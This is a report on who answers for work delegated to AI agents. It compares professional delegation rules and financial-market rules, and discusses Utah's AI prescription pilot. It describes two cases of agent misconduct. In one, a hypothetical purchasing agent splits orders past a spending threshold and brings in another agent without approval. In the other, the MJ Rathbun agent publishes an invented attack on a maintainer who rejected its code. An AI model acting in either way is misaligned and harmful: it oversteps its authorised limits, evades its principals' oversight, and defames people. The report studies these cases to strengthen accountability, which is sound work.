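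The agent can also suggest a justification. Suppose it writes that the office was about to run out of paper. If Mara confirms this and agrees that it excused the missing quotes, she can give the auditor that argument as her own. The argument then explains why she stands by the orders, but not why the agent placed them. If she hasn't been able to find out why the agent placed them, she should say so. "I don't know why it ordered a third time, and these are the records I checked" is more useful to the auditor than a message from the agent that Mara repeats without checking.

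## Who answers for delegated work in the licensed professions?

Mara's auditor may or may not accept "I don't know why it ordered a third time" as an answer, because few companies have settled what a person must answer for when she delegates work to software. Nurses, doctors, lawyers and engineers have long had rules about delegating work to other people. A nurse can't watch an assistant all day or read his mind, but if a patient comes to harm, she has to explain why she gave him the task.

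### What a licence adds to a job

Licensed professionals must pass a test of competence before they receive a licence. Afterwards, a board can require them to answer for their work, and they can lose the licence. The *Model Law* (1999), a template for state statutes from the US National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), provides for examinations, a board with its own powers, and penalties ranging from a reprimand or fine to revocation.

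A board is a forum in Bovens's sense. It can question a doctor even if her hospital is content with what she did, perhaps because it saved money. The hospital can only dismiss her from one job, whereas a board that revokes her licence stops her practising anywhere in its territory. Mara needs no licence to buy paper, so no professional body would question her if her company overlooked the £14,400. If the company dismissed her, another could hire her next week.

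The agent's credential is not much like a licence, because nobody need have tested the agent before issuing it.

### Answering for the choice and answering for the work

Professional rules often separate responsibility for the decision to delegate a task from responsibility for carrying it out. The *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, apply where a state's own law doesn't address the matter. A nurse who delegates stays accountable for the patient overall, while the delegate, who may be an unlicensed assistant, is fully responsible for the task and may not pass it to someone else. The nurse may not delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decisions. Where state law allows, a school nurse might train an assistant to give a pupil insulin, but she couldn't let the assistant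 decide whether to change the dose.

The UK General Medical Council's *Delegation and referral* holds a doctor accountable for her decision to delegate, the instructions she gives and the steps she takes to keep the patient safe. If she is the responsible clinician, she also answers for the patient's overall care. But if she has followed the guidance, she is not accountable for what her colleague then does or fails to do. Lowden (2024) reported in *Doctors 'not accountable' for decisions and actions of associates, says GMC* that the council took this view of physician associates, who treat patients without being doctors. The council was about to start regulating the associates, so they would answer to it themselves.

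The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* (2019) covers lawyers' supervision of other lawyers, and its *Rule 5.3* covers help from anyone else. Both are models that states adapt. A supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the work meets professional standards. She is responsible for a specific act of misconduct only if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed to act. If these rules applied to Mara, she would answer for the third order itself if she saw it in time to cancel it but let it go ahead. If she never looked, she might still answer for poor supervision.

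A comment in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) explains that assistants need particularly careful supervision because they have no legal training and "are not subject to professional discipline". A junior lawyer who invents a case can lose his own licence, but a paralegal who does so has none to lose, so the bar can discipline only the supervising lawyer.

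Engineering requires the person who answers for the work to be the most closely involved in it. US states require a licensed engineer to be in "responsible charge", which the National Society of Professional Engineers, quoting the NCEES model law, defines as direct control and personal supervision. The engineer has to be involved from conception to completion, and reviewing drawings that others have finished isn't enough. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists what the engineer must do, such as setting the method of work and the quality controls, talking to clients, and correcting errors in calculations. North Carolina's board no longer requires the people an engineer supervises to be employees, but NCBELS (2024) explains that she still may not seal work she did not directly control. By this standard, Mara would have done too little even if she had approved all three orders,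 because she would have seen each one only when it was ready to send.

States differ on whether responsible charge includes liability. The California Business and Professions Code excludes financial liability from the term, while the Alabama Administrative Code includes "legal responsibility" for the work in its definition. A Californian engineer may therefore have to answer fully to her licensing board for a failed bridge, while a court decides separately who pays for it.

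### The delegation log

ICH E6(R3), the 2025 version of the international guideline on good clinical practice, lets an investigator delegate clinical trial activities, but she keeps ultimate responsibility for them. The investigator is usually the doctor who runs the trial at a particular hospital. She must make sure that her delegates are qualified and know the parts of the trial plan that concern them, and supervise them in proportion to the risks to participants and data. She must also ensure that someone keeps a written record of who has taken on which activities, though routine clinical care may not need one.

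Most investigators keep and sign a delegation log, which lists each person's name, signature, tasks, and start and end dates. An entry for Mara's agent might read "buyer-7, reorders paper from approved suppliers, 1 to 31 December, tested 27 November, authorised by Mara". The delegation records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would show what authority buyer-7 received. This entry would also show that a named person had judged the agent fit for the task.

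The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* also requires an engineer to keep the records reasonably necessary to establish that she supervised her subordinates regularly and effectively. Such records would help Mara's auditor, because a log of the agent's actions contains little about how Mara supervised it.

| | Nursing (US) | Medicine (UK) | Law (US) | Engineering (US) | Clinical trials |
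|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may delegate? | A licensed nurse, where state law allows | A doctor or a registered associate | A lawyer | The engineer in responsible charge | The investigator |
| What may never be delegated? | Clinical reasoning, judgement and critical decisions | No list in this guidance | Work that other rules reserve for lawyers | Responsible charge itself | Ultimate responsibility |
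| What must the delegator check first? | The patient's stability and the delegate's competence | The colleague's skills, or the supervision available | For outside help, its experience and reputation, among other things | The method of work and the quality controls | Qualifications and knowledge of the trial plan |
| How close is supervision? | Available during the task, with follow-up afterwards | Enough for safe care | Reasonable efforts, allowing for a lack of legal training | Direct control throughout | In proportion to the risks |
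| May the delegate pass the task on? | No | No specific ban | No specific ban | Only if the engineer keeps control | No specific ban |
| Who answers for the decision to delegate? | The nurse | The delegating professional | The supervising lawyer | The engineer | The investigator |
| Who answers for the performance? | The delegate, to a board only if licensed | The colleague | Another lawyer for himself; for an assistant's work, the lawyer | The engineer | The investigator, and licensed staff to their own boards |

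### The five rights applied to Mara's agent

The nursing guidelines condense the decision to delegate into "five rights": the right task, circumstance, person, directions and supervision. The guidelines are detailed enough to apply to a purchasing manager, though they don't bind one.

| Right | What the nursing guidelines require | What Mara's company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The task is in the delegate's job description or a written policy that sets its limits | A policy on which purchases an agent may make |
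| Circumstance | The patient is stable, and the delegate reports any change so that the nurse can reassess | Steady demand, and an agent that stops and reports if stock seems low again the same day |
| Person | The delegate has the skills for this activity | Tests that include split purchases, repeated when the model changes |
| Directions and communication | Specific instructions that the delegate understands, accepts and does not change without asking | The £10,000 threshold in the instructions, and a point at which the agent must ask |
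| Supervision and evaluation | The nurse monitors the task, is available to step in, and evaluates the result | A person who checks the total as well as each order |

The task itself was probably suitable to delegate to Buyer-7, since reordering paper is routine. The circumstance is more doubtful. An office that has just ordered £4,800 of paper should not need the same amount again before lunch, so the second order was a sign that something had changed, perhaps that the stock system didn't count paper on its way. A nursing assistant who noticed a comparable change in a patient would have to tell the nurse before going on. Mara's directions were also too general, because "within company policy" left the agent to work out which policy mattered and how it applied.

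Deciding whether an urgent shortage excused the missing quotes takes judgement, so by analogy with nursing, Mara should have kept that decision. The ban on delegating tasks further would also have stopped buyer-7 from bringing in scout-2 without Mara's agreement.

Some of this was the company's job. The guidelines require a nurse's employer to name a leader to oversee delegation, write down what nurses may delegate and to whom, train delegates, and keep their competency tests on file. If Mara's company did none of this, she could fairly tell the auditor that it had expected her to delegate safely without telling her what the agent could do.

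### What a human delegate does that an agent can't

In nursing, delegation is an agreement between two people. An assistant must refuse a task he isn't competent to do, and he must answer for how he carries out any task he accepts. A company can imitate part of this by programming an AI agent to hand a task back under certain conditions, such as when an order would take the total above £10,000. But someone has to think of those conditions beforehand, whereas an assistant can refuse for a reason nobody foresaw, such as a patient who seems confused that day.

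An agent also can't be held accountable for the work delegated to it. The UK rule that a doctor doesn't answer for her colleague's performance works because the colleague does. If the rule applied unchanged to software, nobody would answer for the performance. The guidance defines delegation as asking a "colleague" to provide care, which seems to exclude software. But it also covers referral to a "service", and a doctor might argue that a company offering AI prescriptions is one. She would then not be accountable for what the service did, provided she was confident that somebody verified its safety and quality. Her argument would be stronger if the company had a named clinician who answered for the results.

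Rule 5.3 is a better fit for agents because it already covers helpers whom the board can't discipline. Examples in the comments on the Massachusetts version include a firm that prints documents and an internet service that stores client files. The lawyer must check the work more closely when the helper is less accountable for it. By this reasoning, an agent needs closer supervision than a paralegal, because a paralegal risks losing their job.

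### How the professions have treated AI

The American Bar Association applied its existing rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Lawyers who use it must understand reasonably well what it can and cannot do, and may not rely on it alone for tasks that need professional judgement. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, if she has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate, she may not have to read every contract.

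Courts have been strict about invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting court filing without reading the cases it cited, six of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, holding the first lawyer responsible for relying on the software and the second for relying on his colleague. He also wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not in itself improper.

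Later penalties went beyond fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at a large firm added citations from ChatGPT to two motions in an Alabama prison case, and two colleagues whose names were on the motions didn't check them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The judge did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and taken reasonable precautions. This matches the supervision rules, under which individuals can be held responsible without their organisation if it took reasonable precautions.

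A lawyer may have to answer even for a client's research. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, an English case from June 2025, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Although the solicitor had not used the software himself, the professional duty to check the research was still his, and the court referred him to his regulator.

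Engineers' bodies take a similar position. NCEES (2025) adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in engineering and surveying. Florida's engineering board, FBPE, says that AI can assist an engineer but cannot replace her judgement or accountability. It also says that when drafting is outsourced, even to a team overseas, a Florida engineer must still review, oversee and seal the final work.

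In all these cases a licensed person signed the work. The rules give less guidance when software does the work and no licensed person signs it.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has been testing that arrangement since January 2026. Residents can pay $4 to renew a prescription through Doctronic, an AI system that covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the system confirms the patient's identity, asks about her medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers her to one of the company's doctors.

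State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, so the company needed an exemption. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited time, but only with the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state's Division of Professional Licensing is therefore a party to the agreement, which runs for 12 months from signing (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The agreement ends in early January 2027 unless the state extends it.

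The state did not consult its medical licensing board. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. But the group overseeing the pilot was made up of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

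That review is meant to shrink in stages. Under the plan described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they do. From then on, the system calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, an earlier account, described the second stage as a check on 10% of cases.

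Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic says that its system agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no patient was harmed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. This is consistent with the claim that no patient was harmed, because a doctor who checks a renewal beforehand can stop it. It does suggest that the early checks are needed to catch unsafe renewals, but the later phases remove most of those checks.

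The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes "safely delegating these repetitive tasks to AI". By nursing's standards, it is hard to identify who is delegating. A nurse looks at a particular patient and decides that a particular task is suitable for someone else to do. In the pilot's last phase, no clinician would make that decision for most patients. Somebody once judged the medicine suitable, but Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the licensing board, says that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months.

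The circumstance is also hard for the system to check. Patients taking some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for thyroid problems, need blood tests to use them safely. Nonalgorithmic quotes a JAMA Internal Medicine article by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no public evidence that the system can see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes, and who wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

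Jaiswal and colleagues also trace who would answer for a mistake. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can turn to a named clinician, a licensing board and an insurer. If the AI makes the same mistake, she faces a developer, a doctor who reviewed some earlier requests, a state agency and a pharmacy, and each can point out that she accepted the terms of service. The terms disclaim a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state has relieved Doctronic of the usual duty to keep and provide her medical record. The company has malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, so she might be paid. It is much less clear who would have to tell her why the system renewed the medicine, or what record they would consult.

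Utah is nevertheless expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two health systems have signed on. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), one new pilot lets an AI system issue first-time acne prescriptions, though doctors must review every case. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has also brought in outside evaluators.

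Slides from the State of Utah describe two ways to organise such systems in future. Under "collaborative practice", the AI works with a doctor who oversees it. Under "physician licensure", it goes through training that the federal drug regulator evaluates, then a "digital residency" that the state monitors. The licensing division could take action afterwards. Like a doctor's licence, a software licence could let the state test competence, and suspending it could stop every copy of the system at once. But the software couldn't account for itself at a disciplinary hearing, so the law would still need to specify which person at the company had to attend.

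### Can anyone supervise work at this pace?

Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, hopes that the technology will let doctors manage thousands more patients. A critic could object that this makes professional supervision impossible. Under their professions' rules, nurses must follow up on each task they delegate, and engineers must stay involved throughout a project. These rules assume that people do the work at a speed another person can keep up with, but an agent can finish a hundred tasks before anyone reads about the first.

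The Utah pilot's 2,317 requests over nine months come to about nine a day, which one doctor could review. But a $4 fee leaves little to pay her with, so the cost of review may create pressure to drop it before the pace of requests does.

Not all the rules require someone to watch every action. British doctors answer for their instructions and precautions, trial investigators supervise in proportion to risk, and Formal Opinion 512 accepts prior testing on a sample in some cases. Sampling works well when an error is visible in a single item, such as a contract summary that omits a clause. Checking individual orders would have worked badly for Mara, because her orders broke the policy only when added together. She would have needed to sample whole days of purchases.

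The objection is stronger against the assumption that human delegates partly supervise themselves. A nurse can safely leave an assistant alone for an hour partly because the assistant will notice if the patient looks ill and has his own job to protect. Without those safeguards, the same absence is riskier. Professional rules therefore seem to call for closer supervision of an agent than of a person, but the agent's speed makes this harder.

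Under the guidelines, a nurse who thinks it inappropriate to delegate a task should do it herself. An engineer who can't control a design may not seal it. For agents, similar rules would limit the work to what someone can properly supervise, even if the software could do far more. Deployers may not like that limit, and it can do serious harm when the alternative is no service at all. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points to doctor shortages and costs that keep patients from renewing their medicines, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets is at risk too. That is a good reason to let software handle the simplest renewals, but not a reason for the patient to lose access to her record or to someone who must answer her questions.

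Slowing the work down is least realistic in financial markets, where firms use software to trade in fractions of a second. Regulators there have looked earlier in the process for someone to question, and in the US some designers of trading algorithms must register by name.

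## How do financial markets tie trading algorithms to named people?

Trading algorithms placed orders in financial markets long before companies had AI agents. A typical one splits an order for 100,000 shares into hundreds of smaller orders so that the purchase doesn't move the price much. It is more predictable than Mara's agent because it follows rules that a programmer wrote, but it can also do a lot before anyone checks on it. Regulators want to know which algorithm acted, and they want a person or firm to answer for it.

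### An algorithm's code in a trade report

An investment firm in the EU must report its share trades to a regulator by the end of the next working day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out the fields in the report. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm inside the firm that decided what to buy or sell, and field 59 identifies the one that decided how to carry out the trade, such as which exchange to use. The firm enters an identifier for a person or a code for an algorithm.

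Suppose Anna Byrne, a trader in Dublin, decides that her firm should buy 10,000 shares in a French company, and an algorithm chooses when and where to buy them. A shortened version of the report might look like this:

| Field | What it contains | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firm | 635400EXAMPLEFIRM012 |
| 28 | Date and time | 2026-12-01T14:05:00.123456Z |
| 30 | Quantity | 10000 |
| 33 | Price in euros | 24.80 |
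| 36 | Exchange | XPAR |
| 41 | The shares | FR00EXAMPLE1 |
| 57 | Investment decision within the firm | IE19850314ANNA#BYRNE |
| 59 | Execution within the firm | EXEC0042 |

Byrne's identifier combines a country code, her date of birth and the first letters of her names, so a regulator could still find her if she changed jobs. The firm makes up the algorithm's code but may never use it for another algorithm, so an investigator can ask years later which one EXEC0042 was. The EU has been reviewing its reporting rules, so the layout of these fields may change.

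If a second algorithm had chosen the shares, field 57 might contain INV0017. The report would then not identify any person, but the firm would still have complied. When a person and an algorithm both contribute to a decision, the firm reports whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand.

The Commission requires this information because, it says, the people or algorithms who make these choices "may thereby be responsible for market abuse". "Responsible" is an odd word for an algorithm such as EXEC0042, which a regulator cannot question. The identifying code helps the regulator find the right program at the right firm, and the firm must then say who was in charge of it.

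These fields also cover only what happens inside the investment firm. Under guidance reproduced on Better Regulation, a legal information service, firms enter "NORE" in field 59 if a client decided how to execute the trade. If Mara's company invested its spare cash in shares and buyer-7 gave the broker exact instructions, the report would identify the company as the buyer but would not mention the agent.

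### Registering the people who design the algorithm

The US has put more emphasis on the people who develop the algorithms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, was concerned that some designers of trading algorithms might claim they did not need to know the securities rules. Since 30 January 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to expand registration requirements for developers of algorithmic trading strategies*, the people at a firm primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying such an algorithm have had to register as securities traders. So have those who supervise or direct this work day to day. They must pass the same exam as human traders and keep up their training.

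FINRA wanted each firm to have one or more people who understood both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm would comply with the rules. It did not want to register every programmer. In an example from the proposal published in the Federal Register (2016), a head trader describes a strategy to a lead developer, whose team writes the code. The head trader and the lead developer must both register, but a junior developer on the team need not. FINRA's aim resembles the tracing condition that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend, which Mara's company may not have met.

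A firm that buys an algorithm off the shelf does not have to register the outsiders who designed it. But the person at the firm who monitors its performance must register, and the firm remains responsible for what the algorithm does.

An AI agent that places share orders on its own would seem to fall under this rule, while one that only suggests trades would not. It is harder to say when someone has "significantly modified" an agent. FINRA defines this as a change to the code that affects how the strategy works. Switching to another supplier of market data generally doesn't count, but changing the index that the strategy follows does. A new instruction in plain English could alter an agent's strategy just as much without anyone changing the code. The language model's provider could also change the agent's behaviour by updating the model, and nobody there would have to register.

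### Limits on the total, and the chief executive's signature

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that can stop orders before they reach the market. These controls must block orders that would take the firm or any of its customers over a preset total financial limit. They must also block orders that are clearly the wrong size or price, or that appear to be duplicates, whether judged singly or over a short period. A similar rule for purchasing would have made Mara's company check the total too, and might have flagged the second £4,800 order as a possible duplicate.

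The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC intended this to make senior managers responsible for regularly reviewing the controls.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how its software went wrong.

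Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight prepared its order router, SMARS, for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code.

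When the programme began on 1 August, the eighth server read the marker the old way and started Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

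| Missing control | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A second technician to check the installation | Nobody noticed that one server still had the old code |
| A test of Power Peg after the 2005 change | The counter had not worked for seven years |
| Alerts that staff were expected to read | 97 automatic emails mentioned Power Peg before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | Nothing stopped 212 orders from becoming millions |
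| An automatic stop at a limit for the whole firm | Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the orders continued |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading |

The technicians made matters worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight had reviewed its controls for the market access rule the year before. It mostly confirmed that the existing controls worked as intended and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The check on Mara's orders would have passed the same review, because it also worked as intended.

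### Who answered for Knight's orders?

The SEC (2013) brought its case against Knight as a firm and called it the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, accept a formal censure, and hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The order does not name the technician, and no individual was a party to the case.

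Signing a yearly certification can become as routine as clicking "approve", even for a chief executive. The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had given him signed statements with a similar error. The SEC treated the defective certificate as a violation by the firm.

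Knight's trades also changed the prices other investors got, some for the better and some for the worse. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The $12 million went to the US Treasury, so none of it compensated the investors who got worse prices. But they could read an 18-page public account of what the software did and why, which is far more than Moffatt learned about Air Canada's chatbot.

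Investigators could give such a full account because Power Peg followed fixed instructions. Once they found the old code and the displaced counter, they knew why the orders had continued. They would have had to run many replays to learn as much about an AI agent, and might still have been unsure.

An algorithm code like the one in EU reports might have misled them at first, because a firm can only report the software it believes it is running. Knight believed all eight servers were running the new software, so it would probably have reported the new software's code for trades that Power Peg made.

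### The UK's senior managers

The UK decides who will answer before anything goes wrong. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the UK's Senior Managers Regime allocates responsibility for a financial firm's regulated activities to named individuals, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. If Knight had been a UK firm under today's regime, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could have looked up which senior manager was responsible for its trading systems and asked what that manager had done to prevent the failure.

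The FCA could penalize her for a software failure in her area only if it showed that she had not taken reasonable steps. Much as under Kiener's strict answerability, the manager owes an explanation because of her role, and a good one can clear her. The regime also makes it harder for everyone involved to blame someone else. Its weakness is that a senior manager may know little about the code, whereas FINRA's rule is aimed at someone who understands it.

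The wider Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires firms to certify each year that certain less senior staff, including people who approve trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* reports that ministers proposed in July 2025 to remove this certification tier from statute to give regulators more flexibility. The government and its regulators want to halve the burden of the whole regime while keeping individual accountability "robust".

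| Rule | Whom or what it identifies | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU transaction reports | A person or an algorithm, for each trade | The firm, which must explain what the algorithm's code refers to |
| FINRA registration | The main designers, developers and day-to-day supervisors | The firm, and registered people for their own conduct |
| US market access rule | The chief executive, through a yearly certificate | The firm, in Knight's case |
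| UK Senior Managers Regime | A senior manager for each area of responsibility | The firm, and the manager if she did not take reasonable steps |

### What the regulators have said about AI agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warned that an agent might exceed the authority its user gave or meant to give it, and that long chains of reasoning could make its results hard to trace or explain. FINRA asked firms to consider how to track an agent's actions and where to involve a person. FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

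In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published in January 2026, senior FINRA official Greg Ruppert wrote that firms were starting to explore AI agents, including ones that analyse the market, generate trading strategies and carry out the trades. He noted that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision is designed for.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests that firms keep agents out of systems for trading, making payments or changing customer accounts. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that FINRA also recommended detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice as many as a year earlier. The recommendations are not new rules, but FINRA has almost ten years'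 experience of registering the people behind trading algorithms.

The FCA has been more willing to let agents act. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, predicts that customers and firms will delegate more decisions to AI, and one of its recommendations is to "enable the foundations for agentic finance". The review covers services such as bank accounts and loans, so it does not settle how the FCA will treat agents in wholesale trading.

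Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) sets out the review's five levels of autonomy. They run from "operator", where AI helps on request, to "observer", where AI carries out approved actions while a person monitors it. In one day, Mara was an "approver" for the first order, which she signed off, and at most an "observer" for the other two.

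Regulation Tomorrow reports that people generally consider the Senior Managers Regime robust where AI supports human decisions. What counts as a reasonable step is less clear when the AI acts and a manager only watches. CMS's *The Mills Review* lists a recommendation that the FCA clarify this as AI becomes more autonomous. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, called reliance on the regime "critical" to keeping pace with change. The FCA promised to publish examples of good and poor practice with AI later in 2026.

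### How much of this would work for other agents?

The market access rule's limit on totals would be the easiest control to apply to AI agents. Mara's company can add up pounds just as a broker can, and block an order before it goes out. But many agents do work that has no total to limit. In the example from Baum and colleagues, the agent that turned students away from their supervisor spent no money and broke no numerical limit, so such a limit would not have stopped it.

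The requirement to register designers would be much harder to extend to general-purpose agents. Designing a trading algorithm is a specialised job, and a firm can list the people who do it. But anyone who can write an instruction can change what a general-purpose agent does, as Mara did when she told hers to keep the storeroom stocked. An exam for every such person would cost far more than most of their agents' mistakes. An exam might make sense for people who configure agents that move large sums or control dangerous equipment, much as other professions reserve certain work for licence holders.

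Naming a responsible manager is cheaper and requires no new law. But a UK senior manager has a strong reason to prepare her answer, because the FCA can demand it and penalise her. If Mara's company named someone to answer for buyer-7, that person might answer only to her employer, and the rival suppliers still could not question her.

Unlike most other markets, financial markets also have a gatekeeper. A trading algorithm can reach an exchange only through a firm that has access, and regulators can fine that firm or end its access. Regulators therefore know which firm to ask, even if the report identifies the algorithm only by its code. By contrast, Mara's agent can send an order to any supplier with a website, and the supplier may be unable to find out who is behind it.

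## Must every agent be traceable to a person?

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands the change is involved. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of acting out of insecurity. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

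The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no AI company was in charge of it or able to shut it down. In theory, whoever deployed it was responsible, but that person's name didn't appear on any of the agent's accounts.

### What outsiders could learn about MJ Rathbun

The agent had a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile, which suggested that the agent ran on OpenClaw. Anyone could read the rejected code and follow a link to the agent's blog.

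A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. A later post on The Shamblog says the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity data did not show whether somebody had told the agent beforehand to retaliate against people who got in its way.

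Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could stay anonymous but had to prove control of the agent by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and posted a statement on the agent's blog, which at least showed control of the blog.

In a statement quoted on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and said the agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

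| Part of the answer | What outsiders could see | What the operator later said | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The crabby-rathbun account and its blog | An OpenClaw agent that used several companies' models | Which model wrote the attack |
| On whose authority? | Nothing | The operator's, to find and fix bugs in scientific software | Who the operator is |
| What did it do? | Its posts and code on GitHub, with times | It also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents | What else it did, since nobody has published other logs |
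| Why? | The reasons in the article itself | The operator did not know, and had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand | Whether that is true |
| Should it have? | An apology that the agent generated | An apology, as The Decoder reports, and an admission of minimal supervision | Why the operator let the agent run for another six days |

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a file of plain-English instructions that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session. One line was "Don't stand down", and another told the agent to champion free speech. But the agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when either line had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that the agent was really a person pretending to be one.

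Shambaugh contrasts this with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, whose reporter attributed AI-generated quotes about the case to him. The reporter apologised, the site admitted the error, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. AI had produced false statements about him in both cases, but only Ars Technica had a name and a reputation to protect.

### Can an arrangement leave no one able to answer?

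Nguyen and colleagues think cases like MJ Rathbun show a problem worse than a missing name. They searched the academic literature, narrowed 472 results and their references to 15 papers, and analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from technical, legal and social-science backgrounds. From the papers and interviews, they identified 20 conditions that can make accountability unachievable, and turned each into a diagnostic question. The questions include whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for harm and whether human oversight can keep up with the system's speed.

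They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The other three were people deferring to the software's judgement, people arguing that AI is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure to neglect accountability.

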